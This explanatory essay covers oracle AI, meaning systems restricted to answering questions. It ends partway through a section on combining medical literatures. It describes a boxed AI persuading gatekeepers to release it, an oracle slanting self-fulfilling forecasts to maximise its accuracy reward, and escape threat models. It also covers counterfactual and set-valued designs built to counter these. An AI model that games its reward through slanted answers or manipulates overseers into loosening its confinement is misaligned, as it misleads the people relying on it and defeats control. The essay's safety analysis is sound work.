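# Oracle AI: does restricting a system to direct answers limit its effects?

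## What is an oracle AI, and what does "direct answers only" mean?

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only permitted output is answers to people's questions. The idea comes from research on how people could use a machine far more intelligent than themselves without losing control of it. Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which describes an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A companion paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined system that has no physical manipulators and exchanges only text messages with the people outside.

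Some proposals also restrict each answer to a word, a number, or "yes" or "no". People disagree about how much such restrictions limit the system's effects, partly because whoever receives the answers can keep and combine them.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other kinds of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the book, describes a "genie" as a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a "sovereign" as one that acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may lie far in the future. In a hospital with a backlog of operations, an oracle could tell the manager which patient has waited longest. A genie told to clear the backlog would rebook the operating theatres itself, and a sovereign would run the theatres from year to year without anyone telling it to. Oracles in this sense already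 exist in narrow fields. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic and does nothing else.

Bostrom also observes that each kind of system could more or less emulate the others. If the hospital asks its oracle for a complete operating theatre schedule and then follows it exactly, the oracle has done most of what a genie would do. The definition restricts the system to affecting the world through its answers, but it doesn't limit how large those effects can be.

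### Where the idea came from, and why people liked it

Computer security researchers were working on a version of this problem by 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how to confine a program so that it could pass information only to its caller. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces AI confinement to Lampson's paper and its distinction between legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, and covert channels, which the designers never meant to carry information. For example, a program that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code. An oracle is a system whose covert channels its designers have tried to close. Its answers are the legitimate channel, which has to stay open for the system to be useful.

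The name "oracle" came from Bostrom. By 2008 the proposal was common enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained about people reinventing it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) reports that people usually begin by claiming that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. He disagreed. To produce superhuman answers, a system has to decide what to find out, which methods to try and which of countless possible replies to give, and these decisions are all forms of search. He thought people overlook the search because telling someone the time feels effortless, when they don't notice the work done by the brain and the watch. The argument shows that good answers require a great deal of selection. It is less clear that the system must select among states of the world as well as among answers, which is what would make an oracle dangerous in the way a sovereign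 is. Yudkowsky thought it would, since more information and better code help with almost any question.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, drew on an old draft by Daniel Dewey to sort the proposals. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum where the taxonomy appeared, gives its main division as one between "true oracular AIs", which have goals and use them to answer, and "oracular non-AIs", which merely compute outputs from inputs. The second group has three informal members:

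- An advisor gathers data and works out what its users ought to do. The hospital might ask it how to prepare for winter.
- A question-answerer gathers data too, but works on a specific question, such as how many beds will be free on Saturday.
- A predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data, for example next month's admissions given the last ten years of them.

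According to the entry, a question-answerer can also be hard to tell from an advisor, and in practice often only the wording of the question separates them. A hospital that asks "Which of these two plans will leave fewer patients waiting?" is requesting a fact about the future, but it will treat the reply as a recommendation.

An oracle is appealing because it has no actuators, so a flawed one cannot build or move anything, and a person has to carry out any action based on its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is also much easier to achieve than a safe autonomous AI, because designers would have to specify less. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, and would build very different machines. They would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.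 That description is far shorter than a full account of anyone's values, though the paper warns against taking length too literally as a measure of difficulty.

According to the taxonomy, by contrast, an oracle with goals can have deep effects even through a narrow channel, so it is safe only if its goals fit human ones completely, and anyone able to arrange that could build the fully aligned machine instead. The two positions differ mainly over how large an answer's effects can be. A short specification such as "answers accurately" is enough if those effects are small, but it leaves out nearly everything that matters if answers can have almost any effect. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took an intermediate position, concluding that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

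Oracle AIs are still being proposed. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) discuss whether anyone could build one. They name Scientist AI as a prominent example, a planned system that would form theories and answer questions without goals of its own. They doubt that a very capable oracle would remain the only one, or stay isolated, for long, since building one would be evidence that others can exist.

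### A ladder of restrictions

If the answers are the channel, the obvious next move is to narrow them. The proposals form a rough ladder.

The least restricted oracle may answer with any text. This arrangement is the most useful, but it worried the Oxford group most because free text leaves room for persuasion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites a set of role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and others played gatekeepers, who would earn ten dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. Five games with one talented arguer are too few to show how often this would happen, but they give reason to doubt that a human reader is a reliable barrier.

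At the next level down, the inquirer (the person or program that chooses the questions and keeps the answers) may ask only narrow questions and gets only narrow answers. For example, if the inquirer asks "How many beds will be free on Saturday?", the system answers "42" and doesn't comment on staffing.

At the next level down, the oracle can only pick its answer from a list that the operator has vetted once, in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a low-bandwidth oracle. One of their example lists contains the companies on a stock exchange. The hospital's list might contain the names of its twelve wards.

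The narrowest list of permitted answers in the Oxford paper is "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Limited to these, a manipulative system would need considerably longer to win anyone over. The paper acknowledges that a richer answer, such as a probability to three significant figures, gives the system more room to manipulate but also saves follow-up questions, each of which is another opportunity to do so. If the hospital has a hundred beds, one numerical answer settles how many will be free. With only "yes" and "no", the manager has to keep halving the range ("More than fifty?", "More than twenty-five?") and may need seven questions to arrive at the same 42.

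The last measure is to reset the system after each answer, so that it carries nothing over to the next question. The other measures narrow what a single answer can contain, and a designer can add a reset to any of them. According to the Oxford paper, resetting stops certain long-term plans from forming. The person asking the questions can still keep a record of the answers.

### Direct answers and unchained answers

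"Direct answer" is a term from the logic of questions. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, in a 1976 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* takes as a starting point, describe it as a reply that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". Suppose the question is who was President of the USA in 1978. "Someone over three inches tall" is incomplete, and "Jimmy Carter, and he came from Georgia" includes more than is needed. "Jimmy Carter was the President" is a direct answer. "Gerald Ford was the President" is also a direct answer, even though it is false, because directness concerns how the reply fits the question. An oracle that gives only direct answers can therefore still give wrong ones.

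The word "just" matters most because it rules out surplus content, and without that limit an answer need not be narrow. Some later theories count any reply that resolves the question as an answer, even if it says more than the question requires. Under that standard, an oracle asked about Saturday's beds could give the bed count and a page of advice on discharging patients without breaking the rule.

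Restricting a system to direct answers is hard because theories differ on which replies count as answers. Under Charles Hamblin's theory of questions, "Paul is coming" is an answer to "Who is coming to dinner?" Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof require an exhaustive answer, such as "only Paul and Nina are coming", so that the possible answers divide all the ways the world could be into classes that never overlap. Philosophers have not settled whether every question has a definite set of direct answers, so a designer has to specify which replies count for each type of question.

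Direct answers are easiest to specify for what Belnap and Steel call elementary questions. A whether-question lists its possible answers, such as yes or no, or Italy, Spain or Germany. A which-question ("What is the smallest prime number greater than 12?") may have infinitely many possible answers, but they all have the same form. Why-questions differ because they ask for explanations, and the possible explanations can't be listed. An oracle confined to elementary questions therefore can't explain its answers, which weakens one of the attractions of the design. The manager who reads "42" still decides whether to act on it, as intended, but has no reasoning to check.

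A system restricted to direct answers also has trouble with questions that rest on false assumptions. Suppose someone asks which surgeon will operate in theatre 3 on Friday, when the theatre is closed. Every direct answer names a surgeon and is therefore false. The helpful reply, that the theatre is closed, denies an assumption of the question. Logicians call this a corrective answer, and most do not count it as direct. "Undetermined" and "I don't know" are not direct answers either, but a system that cannot give such a reply would have to name a surgeon or stay silent.

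"Unchained", unlike "direct", is not an established term. Here it means that the system does not build on its earlier answers or draw further conclusions for the person asking. If a pharmacist asks whether a certain drug is out of stock and then whether a patient on ward 3 needs it tonight, an unchained oracle answers "yes" to both questions but does not add that the patient will go without. The restriction applies to the output, so the system may still compute at great length to reach either answer.

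One existing proposal, the reset, removes the memory that chaining would need. Armstrong and O'Rourke also want to remove the motive by making the oracle's reward episodic, so that it depends only on the next answer and not on how things stand after many questions. Otherwise, they warn, the system might produce a series of outputs that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Both measures constrain only the oracle, so the pharmacist can still combine its answers.

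### Three ways an answer can have effects

Back to the hospital, where the manager asks every week how many patients will come to the emergency department on Saturday.

The simplest effect occurs when someone believes a single answer and acts on it. The oracle answers "200", its honest best estimate. The hospital puts the figure on its website, a few dozen people with sprained ankles decide to see their own doctor on Monday, and 170 turn up, though nobody intended to change the number. When a prediction changes the outcome it was supposed to describe, Mattsson and colleagues call the problem performativity.

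Now suppose the oracle earns reward for accuracy, and the hospital prepares for exactly the number of patients forecast and sends any others to a neighbouring hospital. Around 200 people usually come. If the oracle answers "150", the hospital takes 150 patients and sends the rest away, so the forecast is perfectly accurate. A system that chooses its answers to earn reward will settle on 150. Its answers are then slanted to serve that aim, even though each is only a number and each comes true. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

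The remaining route requires no fault in the oracle. The hospital will hold an unannounced fire drill on one weekday this week, and the management wants the day kept secret. A nurse knows from earlier years that a drill requires the fire officer on site and no operations under way. She asks whether the fire officer will be on site on each weekday, one day at a time, and gets "yes" for Tuesday and Thursday. She then asks in the same way whether the operating theatres will be empty, and gets "yes" for Thursday and Friday. She concludes that the drill is on Thursday. None of her ten questions mentioned a drill, and every answer was true, direct, unchained and drawn from a list of two. Resetting the oracle after each answer would not have prevented this. The nurse combined the answers with her background knowledge, meaning whatever an inquirer already knows or can find out without the oracle.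 The combination argument is the claim that limits on single answers do not limit what someone can conclude from many of them.

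## How can a single direct answer change the world?

An oracle's answer has no effect until someone believes it and acts on it. Researchers have measured how readily people do this with chatbots. A chatbot has more freedom than an oracle because it can choose its arguments and keep a conversation going, but both have only text to work with.

### How far text moves its readers

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The researchers instructed each model to argue for one side of an issue from a pool of 707. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side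 in the average set-up, and an estimated 15.9 points in the most persuasive one. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the original shift.

Some participants in the study only read a 200-word message, which is closer to what an oracle does when it gives one answer and stops. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than the message, so the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly a third less than conversation did. Most of the remaining effect seems to come from information. People changed their minds by about 0.3 points more for each checkable claim a model made. The most persuasive set-ups also produced more false claims, but instructing a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

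A system may change people's beliefs without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. When a model argued against the theory, people's confidence in it fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, confidence fell by 11.6 points. Halving the length of the replies didn't noticeably weaken the effect, and in a second experiment a single message had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. Only removing the facts and arguments made a large difference, reducing the fall to 3.8 points. The groups were too small to detect modest differences, so shorter replies may still be somewhat less effective. Even the shortened conversations ran to almost 600 words, far longer than a direct answer such as a single number.

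*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of a short direct answer. Its 304 participants judged whether factual claims were true, then saw one AI answer to a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place. The answers were always correct, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Participants judged 63.3% of the claims correctly before reading the answers and 80.0% afterwards. Half of the answers contained a single fact with a single source, and the fuller answers changed beliefs more. Designers who shorten answers can therefore expect to reduce their influence, but not to remove it.

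People also act on what they read. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Supplying information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. It was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

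Participants in all of these experiments had to read what an AI had written on a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

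The covert assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, usually only in passing, and four in ten people never encountered the subject. The effects of persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models obtained more charitable donations than professional canvassers, but only 14% of their effect on attitudes remained when the researchers contacted participants again.

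An oracle restricted to direct answers has even fewer chances to influence people than the covert assistant, because it can't raise a subject. But its reader has chosen the subject and is waiting for the answer. The hospital manager who asks how many patients will come on Saturday has no political loyalty to defend and intends to plan around the number. These experiments suggest that people will often believe a relevant fact from an AI system, though not that a few words can make anyone do anything. A forecast can change what happens simply because people believe it.

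### Forecasts that make themselves true

When the hospital published its forecast of 200 patients, some people stayed away and the forecast turned out too high. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a newspaper asks an AI how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run, and prints the answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how the bank's customers might respond. If the newspaper prints 30%, the real chance of a run becomes about 25%. If it prints 75%, enough people withdraw their money to make the chance about 77%. Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, exactly match the real chance once people have read them. Such forecasts are called self-consistent, or in mathematics, fixed points.

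Social scientists once doubted that anyone could publish a correct forecast of people who react to forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it was impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the public's response has no sudden jumps. In the bank example, the real chance can't be lower than the forecast if the newspaper prints 0%, or higher if it prints 100%, so without jumps the two must be equal for some forecast in that range.

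The question "How likely is a run?" may have several correct answers, because announcing a forecast can change how likely a run is. One of these answers would probably leave the bank standing, and another would probably ruin it. Limiting the oracle to a single number doesn't help, because each correct answer is a single number. Whatever determines which one the oracle gives also helps determine what happens to the bank.

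If the oracle is rewarded for accuracy, its choice of answer depends on the scoring method. Designers usually use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster who can't influence events does best, on average, by reporting exactly what it believes. A common version deducts the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If customers respond as Oesterheld and colleagues describe, the average deduction is 0.09 for printing either 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for printing 60%, because the outcome is then harder to predict. Printing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and gives the smallest average deduction, 0.054. An oracle that chooses answers for their score would therefore announce that a run is certain, even though printing 10% would have made the chance of a run only 10%.

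The problem extends beyond this bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent when forecasts influence outcomes. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as desired. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are three or more outcomes.

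### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose avoiding the problem by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. (Their low-bandwidth oracle lacks this protection, since people always read the answer it chooses from the list.) They assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, will escape if that serves its goal, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it.

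Suppose the hospital manager asks how many patients will come on Saturday. Call the true number F and the oracle's answer o. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The oracle produces o, and a random device decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding an erasure event, E. It happens rarely, say for one question in a hundred.
2. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the manager read the answer.
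3. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until Saturday, looks up the number of patients, and gives the oracle a score, S(F, o), for its accuracy.

The whole reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Now let S be the squared penalty from the bank example, so that S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Only the erased cases count, and there the average score is

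−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)².

Here E(F | E) means the expected value of F given that the erasure happens, and Var(F | E) measures how much F varies in those cases. The oracle can't change this variation, but it can bring the remaining term to zero, its best possible value, by setting o equal to E(F | E). If 190, 200 and 210 patients are equally likely on a Saturday when nobody has read the forecast, the best answer is 200. Any other proper scoring rule leads to the same answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks the average penalty per question but doesn't change which answer is best.

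This removes the incentive for the slanted forecast of 150 patients, which came true only because the hospital turned the rest away. Under the new rule, the oracle gets no reward when the manager reads "150", however accurate it turns out to be. When nobody reads it, the hospital has no reason to turn anyone away, so about 200 patients come and the penalty is 50², or 2,500. The rule also removes the incentive to write a message persuading someone to open the box, because the message can work only if someone reads it, and the oracle gets no reward for an answer that is read.

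The argument depends on an automatic scorer that the oracle can't tamper with, and on an oracle whose goal is limited to the current question. Readers of *Oracle paper*, a forum post announcing the design, questioned the second assumption. One suggested that the oracle could put the same manipulative message in every answer and wait for someone to read it. The post's author replied that each reward covers one episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer, so waiting would not increase the oracle's reward. Another reader asked why the system would stay within that limit. The author answered that the designers choose the reward and can train the system one episode at a time. The mathematics identifies the answer that earns the most reward, but it can't guarantee that training will produce a system that pursues only that reward.

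### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke also tested the design on a small scale by training a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i. If people read it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 0.7 times that amount plus 0.6 times the forecast.

Company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so the counterfactual oracle learns to answer "6". When the public reads this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. A self-consistent forecast x, one that would still be correct after the public read it, would have to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5.

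The network learned only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the answers people read. Under the formula, a company always earns 30% more than the oracle predicted if people have read the forecast. More training wouldn't help, because the network already correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer.

The experiment confirms that the reward rule behaves as derived in a case where forecasts have a simple, known influence. It doesn't test resistance to manipulation, because a network this small can't plan to manipulate anyone.

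### What the design costs

A machine must be able to score the answer without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is the question of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, when an erasure happens, someone gives the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. A manager could ask how many hospital beds will be free in March, but not whether the hospital treats its nurses fairly, because the machine would have nothing to measure.

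The manager also has to accept that some answers will be erased. If she responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and acting on its answer, the first oracle may anticipate this and forecast a Saturday on which the hospital follows the second oracle's advice. Everyone who relies on the design must therefore avoid asking erased questions again. A reader of the forum post suggested having the oracle assume that all of its future answers will be erased too. The author objected that the oracle would then describe the behaviour of someone who had asked repeatedly and never received a reply.

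The drawback Heitzig emphasises is that the answer "describes the wrong world". It describes a world in which nobody has read the forecast, which stops being true once the manager reads it. How much this matters depends on the question. Reading a forecast of tomorrow's rain does not affect the rain, but the chance of a run on the bank may be very different if the newspaper prints a number than if it prints nothing.

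People sometimes want to know what would happen if no one read the oracle's answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, ones that prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. If the manager asks how many patients will catch an infection on ward 3 next month, she wants to know how many would catch one without a warning, so that she can prevent those infections. A counterfactual oracle gives her that number. If she has the ward cleaned and fewer patients are infected, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong.

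Holtman also proposes a version that never hides an answer from the real user. The oracle works out its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. The manager no longer loses one answer in a hundred, but the difficulty with second oracles remains, and the system loses its direct evidence of what happens when people see nothing. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those told them no more about the matter at hand than a blank screen would.

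### Reporting a range instead of one number

Heitzig, by contrast, sees no point in designing away an oracle's influence, because people consult it in order to be influenced. The danger, on this view, lies in letting the system choose among several self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. Announcing a probability of 0.1 would make it true, and so would announcing 0.9. The same holds for 0.8, though only precariously. Her question doesn't determine which of these numbers the oracle gives, so the oracle's choice affects her chance of success.

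The proposed solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, found by a fixed rule. Heitzig requires the set to contain every probability that could result from readers adopting some part of it, and no others. This allows for readers who take only part of the answer seriously, such as a founder who is told "0.1 or 0.9", ignores the pessimistic figure and acts on the other. It would be too weak to require only that the real probability, once people have read the set, falls inside it. The full range from 0 to 1 would always pass, and so would 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone, leaving the oracle with the same choice as before. By a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, there is always a smallest set that meets Heitzig's condition, and the oracle must report it.

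If the oracle must report an unbroken range, that range often runs from what would happen with no answer to the forecast people would settle on if they kept publishing the latest result and asking again. For company 20, publishing 6 produces a profit of 7.8, publishing 7.8 produces 8.88, and the sequence climbs towards 10.5. Heitzig's rule would give "between 6 and 10.5", with the counterfactual oracle's answer at the bottom and the self-consistent forecast at the top. This form requires that higher forecasts never lower the outcome, that the outcome never jumps suddenly as the forecast changes, and that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values in it would.

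The startup doesn't meet all of these conditions, and the method works less neatly there. Heitzig supposes that the founder would have a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gave no answer. The smallest permissible set then includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast, but it reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which tells the founder very little. The oracle's designers, rather than the oracle, must choose between the two versions, and they can do so in advance and in public.

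The oracle would also need to predict how people would react to every report it might give, although it only sees their reaction to the one it gives. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this. A range is also hard to reconcile with the rule about direct answers, since the direct answer to "How likely?" is one number. In cases like the bank, an oracle that must give one number has to choose which outcome to favor.

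Counterfactual and set-valued oracles remove an incentive to slant answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal through training that ignores the consequences of answers, and their safety argument explicitly excludes human misuse of an honest predictor. None of these designs limits what readers do with true answers. The nurse who worked out the date of the fire drill didn't change anyone's schedule by reading the answers, so a counterfactual oracle would have had no incentive to answer differently. She would still have found the date unless an erasure hid one of the oracle's replies.

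## Can an inquirer reach a conclusion that nobody asked the system about?

The nurse found the date of the fire drill, but one example doesn't show how far the combination argument reaches. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The oracle gives true, direct and unchained answers to every question its operator permits.
2. The inquirer can keep these answers and use them together.
3. The inquirer also has background knowledge.
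4. Some conclusion follows from the background knowledge and the answers together, but not from the background knowledge alone, and none of the permitted questions asks for it.
5. The inquirer can find suitable questions and draw the inference.
6. So the inquirer can reach a conclusion that nobody asked the oracle about, even though every answer obeyed the restrictions.

Steps 1 to 3 should cause little dispute. Step 1 assumes that the restrictions work as the designer intends. Step 2 concerns the inquirer's memory, not the oracle's. Step 4 is the logical claim that such conclusions exist. Step 5 is a claim about the skill of people and programs, and is easier to dispute than step 4.

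The combination argument is about restrictions on the form of each answer, such as its length. Restricting the subjects an inquirer may ask about can still work. If the operator had refused all questions about the operating theatres, the nurse would have known only that the fire officer would be on site on Tuesday and Thursday, and she couldn't have chosen between them.

### An inquirer, a theory and a source of answers

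In the 1980s the logician Jaakko Hintikka began to describe inquiry as a game of questions. His interrogative model of inquiry has two players, the Inquirer and a source of information that he called Nature or an oracle. Hamami sets out the rules in *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry*. The Inquirer starts with a theory T of background knowledge and wants to establish a conclusion C. In an interrogative move, the Inquirer asks the source a question and adds the answer to the premises. In a deductive move, the Inquirer draws a logical inference from the premises collected so far. Hintikka's early version assumes that the Inquirer can't ask whether C is true, so it suits the case of an operator who wants to withhold C.

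Let A stand for all the answers that the source is willing to give. Hintikka, Ilpo Halonen and Arto Mutanen proved that the Inquirer can establish C exactly when

T ∪ A ⊢ C,

which means that a proof leads from the theory and the answers, taken together, to C. If the source answers nothing, the Inquirer has only the consequences of T. If T is empty and the source answers everything, the Inquirer can establish every truth about the situation that the language can express. Most inquiries fall somewhere between these extremes. In all of them the Inquirer gets more than a list of answers, because each answer joins the premises and brings its consequences with it.

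The fire drill shows how this works. The nurse's theory has two parts:

- The drill will take place on exactly one day from Monday to Friday.
- If the drill is on a given day, the fire officer is on site that day and the operating theatres are empty.

The second part runs in one direction only. The officer may come in for other reasons, so a "yes" never proves that a drill will happen, but a "no" rules the day out. The nurse asked ten questions. Had she chosen each question in the light of the previous answer, five would have been enough:

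1. Will the fire officer be on site on Monday? "No." The drill isn't on Monday.
2. Will the fire officer be on site on Tuesday? "Yes." Nothing follows yet.
3. Will the theatres be empty on Tuesday? "No." The drill isn't on Tuesday.
4. Will the fire officer be on site on Wednesday? "No." The drill isn't on Wednesday.
5. Will the fire officer be on site on Friday? "No." The drill isn't on Friday.

Only Thursday remains, and she hasn't asked about it. An operator who searched the record for "Thursday" or "drill" would find nothing.

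A visitor who read the same five answers but didn't know what a drill requires would learn only a little about the fire officer's week. What an answer reveals therefore depends on T, which the operator usually can't see.

In *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988), Nature may also give a false answer when it has no true one available. The false answer becomes a premise like any other, so valid reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Step 1 of the combination argument sets this possibility aside. An unreliable oracle would therefore give some protection against the nurse, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital.

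Hamami extends the model to an inquirer who questions several sources. In one example, there are three sources and four statements, p, q, r and s, and no source knows whether any particular one is true. The inquirer can still establish that r is true, because one source knows that p or r is true and another knows enough to rule out p being true without r. The inquirer can also establish r by asking three "if ... then" questions, without asking whether r is true.

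The general result is that questioning can settle exactly those statements that follow from what the inquirer and the sources know between them. An operator therefore can't protect a conclusion by splitting knowledge between two oracles if the same person can question both. But if neither the nurse nor the oracle knows anything about the theatres, the nurse can't discover the drill by questioning the oracle.

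### Breaking a large question into small ones

Hintikka's model records which questions the Inquirer asks, but it doesn't treat one question as a reason for asking another. The logician Andrzej Wiśniewski developed a logic that does. *Questions and Inferences* (Wiśniewski, 2001) gives two conditions for deriving a smaller question from a larger one. First, if the larger question has a true answer and the premises are true, the smaller one must have a true answer too. Second, every possible answer to the smaller question must help narrow down the larger one. "Did Andrew leave for the US?" fails the second condition if the larger question is whether he left for Chicago or New York.

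In Wiśniewski's example, a man called John has left for Paris, London, Kiev or Moscow. The inquirer knows that John went to Paris or London if he left in the morning, and to Moscow if he didn't. The inquirer also knows that John went to London if and only if he took his famous umbrella.

The inquirer first asks whether John left in the morning. If the answer is "no", John went to Moscow. If it is "yes", the inquirer asks about the umbrella, where "yes" means London and "no" means Paris. The inquirer learns where John went after at most two questions, neither of which mentions a city.

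Wiśniewski calls a branching plan of this kind an erotetic search scenario, from the Greek word for a question. The plan must specify what to do after every possible answer to each question the inquirer asks. By definition, none of the smaller questions has the same set of direct answers as the main one, so the inquirer can answer the main question without asking it, even in different words.

Wiśniewski also proves what he calls the Golden Path Theorem. If the main question has a true direct answer and the starting premises are true, at least one path through the scenario contains only true statements and ends in a true answer. The inquirer follows that path by getting true answers to the questions along it. The nurse's five questions are one path through such a scenario, and different answers would have led her along another.

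An inquirer can settle a question by asking smaller ones. Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, works through the case where p is true if and only if q and r are both true. Suppose a patient can go home today if and only if her blood test is clear and a relative can collect her. Someone who wants to know whether she can go home first asks about the blood test. If it isn't clear, she stays, and no further question is needed. If it is clear, asking whether a relative can collect her settles the matter.

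The same method works for any yes–no question built from simpler statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". An inquirer can always ask about the simplest statements in the question instead. An operator who allows only elementary questions therefore makes the inquirer take more steps, but withholds no information. The method can't handle questions that lack a definite set of direct answers, and neither can an oracle confined to direct answers.

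### The yes–no theorem

Hintikka and his colleagues also proved, in Hamami's statement of the result, that an inquirer who can establish a conclusion by questioning can do so by asking only yes–no questions, which allow the narrowest kind of answer.

The theorem depends on three conditions. First, there must be some successful inquiry, using questions of any form, that leads to the conclusion. Second, the inquirer must be free to ask any yes–no question, including one that nothing in the background theory suggests. Hintikka and his colleagues proved the theorem for an extended version of their logic that adds this freedom. Third, a source that gave information in reply to one question must confirm it in reply to another. Hamami's version ensures this by assuming that sources say only what they know and answer whenever their knowledge settles the question.

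The proof starts with the successful inquiry and replaces each question with one that asks whether the answer it received is true. The source will say "yes" every time, so the inquirer ends up with the same premises and reaches the same conclusion after the same number of questions. If the original inquiry never produced C as an answer, the new one never asks about C.

In the hospital example, the proof replaces the manager's question about Saturday's beds with "Will exactly 42 beds be free?", but only someone who already knows the answer would know to ask that. A manager who doesn't know it has to go back to halving the range. Hintikka and his co-authors described the theorem as almost trivial technically and said that the replacement is possible only with hindsight.

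The theorem shows that replacing free answers with "yes" and "no" rules out none of the conclusions an inquirer could in principle reach. It gives no method for finding the questions and no estimate of how many an inquirer will need without hindsight. To rule out a conclusion, an operator has to break one of the theorem's conditions, for instance by refusing yes–no questions about the theatres.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

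Real knowledge is rarely as tidy as the premises logicians choose. The best-known real example of combining pieces of knowledge comes from medicine and involves no AI.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He ran no experiment, but combined two sets of published articles whose authors took no notice of each other's work. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compares 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. He called findings of this kind "undiscovered public knowledge" because the articles were publicly available but, as far as he could tell, nobody had published the conclusion.

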